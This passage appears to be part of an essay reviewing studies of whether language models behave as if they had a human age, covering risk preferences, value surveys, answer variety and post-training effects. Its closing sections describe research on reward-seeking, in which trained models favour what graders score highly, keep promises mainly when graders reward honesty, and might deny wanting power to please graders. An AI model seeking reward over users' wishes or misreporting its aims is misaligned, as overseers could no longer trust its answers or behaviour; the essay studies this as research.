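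Another way to test whether a model's caution comes from an implied age is to give it people's real ages. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, then had the models choose between lotteries in each person's place. Both models were more cautious than the people themselves. If GPT-4o were cautious only because it imitated someone middle-aged, the correct ages should have removed the difference, so at least some of its caution had another source unless it largely ignored the ages.

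### Values that point to different ages

Questions about values provide more measures to compare, some of which change with age in opposite directions. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) showed 44 models replies to questions that people had put to chatbots or advice columns. The models rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. A reply counted as a measure of power values, for example, only if people who cared more about power tended to agree with it more. The scores were relative, like those Smallenbroek and Stanciu calculated for Dutch adults.

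Most models scored high on benevolence (care for the people close to you), security and self-direction (independent thought and action). They scored low on power, achievement and tradition. *Value Portrait* also reports how these values differ by age among 37,498 Europeans. Four of them rise or fall steadily:

| Value | In most models | In older people | Age the models seem closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
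| Achievement | Low | Lower | Old |
| Security | High | Higher | Old |
| Tradition | Low | Higher | Young |
| Self-direction | High | Lower | Young |

A person who cares little about achievement and a lot about security would seem old, but their independence and indifference to tradition would seem young. The four traits together don't match any single age. Placing little value on power is a weaker clue to age, because the human evidence shows no clear decline in power values as people get older.

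A blend of ages would also have trouble producing this pattern, because blending can only move a score towards the middle of the human range. It can't make a model care less about achievement than the oldest group and less about tradition than the youngest. The models may not have gone that far, though. "Low" here means low compared with the model's other values, and people of every age may rank tradition below benevolence. Researchers would need to compare the models' scores with those of each age group to find out.

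The pattern may also depend on the test. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 106 models 150,000 questions each, based on the World Values Survey, and converted the answers into Schwartz's ten values. Achievement came first for Claude Opus 4.6 and third for GPT-4o. Stimulation, the wish for novelty and excitement, came first for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Older people score lower on both values, so on this test the models seem young. Models that seem old when they rate advice and young when they answer an opinion survey probably don't have a stable attitude to achievement from which an age could be inferred.

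Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed psychological tests of language models in *Large language model psychometrics* and concluded that researchers have not yet settled whether such tests measure anything meaningful in a model or just its skill at mimicry.

The evidence on values therefore counts against a single fixed age, but it doesn't establish the no-age hypothesis, because none of these studies tested whether an age or blend of ages that fits some of a model's answers also predicts the rest.

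### Less variety than people

A mixture should also affect how much a model's answers vary. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 100 separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B play a foraging game that 764 people had also played. Players choose one of nine locations. Location x is worth x² points, from 1 at the nearest to 81 at the furthest, but a predator is more likely to attack at further locations and each attack loses the player 10 points. Players have to learn the chance of an attack from experience.

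The researchers summarised each player's attitude to risk with an exponent, θ, much like the α in the smartphone study, where a θ below 1 means the player is cautious. The copies of Llama had an average θ of 0.65, a little below the human average of 0.74. They varied less than people did, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 0.33.

If each copy had imitated a different person from a crowd of all ages, the copies should have varied about as much as people do. Their smaller variation counts against the version of the mixture hypothesis in which a model takes on a new speaker in each conversation. It does not show that the model imitates a fixed age, because people of the same age also differ a great deal. Self-rated willingness to take risks declines most steeply with age for risks at work, but even there age accounts for only about 6% of the variance if ages are spread as in the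 German panel. The standard deviation among people of the same age would therefore be only about 3% smaller than in the whole population. A model that imitated a different 40-year-old each time would still vary almost as much as people of all ages do.

The narrow range suggests that the copies were not imitating distinct individuals. They might instead have blended many people in every choice. Each copy made 120 choices before it was paired with a partner, so the differences between people would largely average out and leave the copies much alike. The copies would also be alike if Llama had one disposition of its own, with or without an age. One game with one model can't distinguish these possibilities, and the variety of a model's output also depends on settings that users can change.

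Other models also vary less than people, though by very different amounts. Of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues examined in more detail, 11 had less varied values than the population of any country in the survey. In Wightman and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77% of the questions it answered. GPT-5.5 did so for 54% and DeepSeek V4 for 15%. DeepSeek's variation may not come from imitating people of different ages, because uncertainty about how to answer also makes a model's answers vary.

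### How post-training could hide ambition

*Value Portrait* attributes the models' low scores on power and achievement to post-training, which rewards replies that seem ethical and socially acceptable. Suppose, for example, that between 25% and 35% of people in every age group say they like to be in charge, that a base model gives this answer 30% of the time, and that the people who rate replies find it off-putting in an assistant. If training on their ratings divides the odds of that answer by ten, the model will give it 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%, of the time. This is below the rate for every age group, so no blend of age groups could produce it.

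Post-training could also work by selecting a modest persona, as the persona selection model suggests. That persona might well have an age, and its modesty should show in other behaviour too. If training instead only makes one kind of answer less likely, the model may be just as likely to take charge of a project as before.

Zhang and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models and found evidence that post-training can make models less like people. In every case they report, post-training made the answers less varied and moved the average. In earlier Llama models the average moved in a direction well away from human values, but in Qwen models it moved almost directly towards them.

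The most heavily developed models tended to be the furthest from the human mean. On the study's scale, people differ from each other by 0.53 on average. The open models in the detailed comparison averaged 0.75 from the human mean, and the proprietary ones 0.98. Proprietary models differ from open ones in size and training text as well as post-training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between versions of the same model.

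Low power scores are only partly reassuring, because models' statements about themselves don't reliably match their conduct. In the foraging game, partners also shared the outcomes and then divided the credit or blame. People who claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures tended to give less weight to their partner's preferences. Okada and colleagues found a weaker link in copies of Llama that had been assigned attitudes to risk, and it disappeared once they accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. A copy's account of its own responsibility was therefore a poor guide to how it would treat its partner. Similarly, a model that denies any interest in power might still seek it.

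### A drive that comes from training

Post-training can also add drives that the model did not learn from human writers. In reinforcement learning, a grader (often another program) scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do the task well, or it might learn to work out what the grader scores highly and provide that, which is called reward-seeking. The two tendencies look the same whenever the grader's scores match what the user wants.

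In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. They trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the first style 70% of the time and the second copy uses it 30% of the time, the model favors the grader's preferred style by 40 percentage points. A model that acted only on users' preferences would favor the users' preferred style by a similar margin.

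Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference between them changed much less and stayed near zero. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular. This also affected its honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish its task only by using it. A late version was much more likely to keep its promise if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty rather than finishing the task. This belief made little difference to an early version.

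The method seems to measure what it is meant to. When Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat its graders, the average gap rose from 33 points to 86. But the o3 results come from one training run of an old model, and the versions tested had no safety training, so the results don't show how strongly current public models seek reward.

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest why this tendency might become more common. Suppose training includes 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets reinforced on 1% of the tasks, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, could help with all of them. Reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it was rare at first. In the model, the rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for this to happen. This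 prediction comes from a toy model, but developers do train language models on a wide range of tasks.

Reward-seeking is not obviously tied to any human age. A 16-year-old may try to please an examiner and a 50-year-old may try to please a manager, and the theories of human ageing do not predict that a model would try less hard to please its grader over time. In o3, reward-seeking increased as training continued. A model might also seek reward as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues include models that please their graders to gain influence later. A model could therefore come to seek power for reasons that have little to do with the ambitions of the people whose text it learned from.

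Reward-seeking would also make questionnaires about power much less useful. A model that gives the answers it thinks graders would like will deny wanting power if it expects them to dislike ambition, whether or not it would seek power given the chance.
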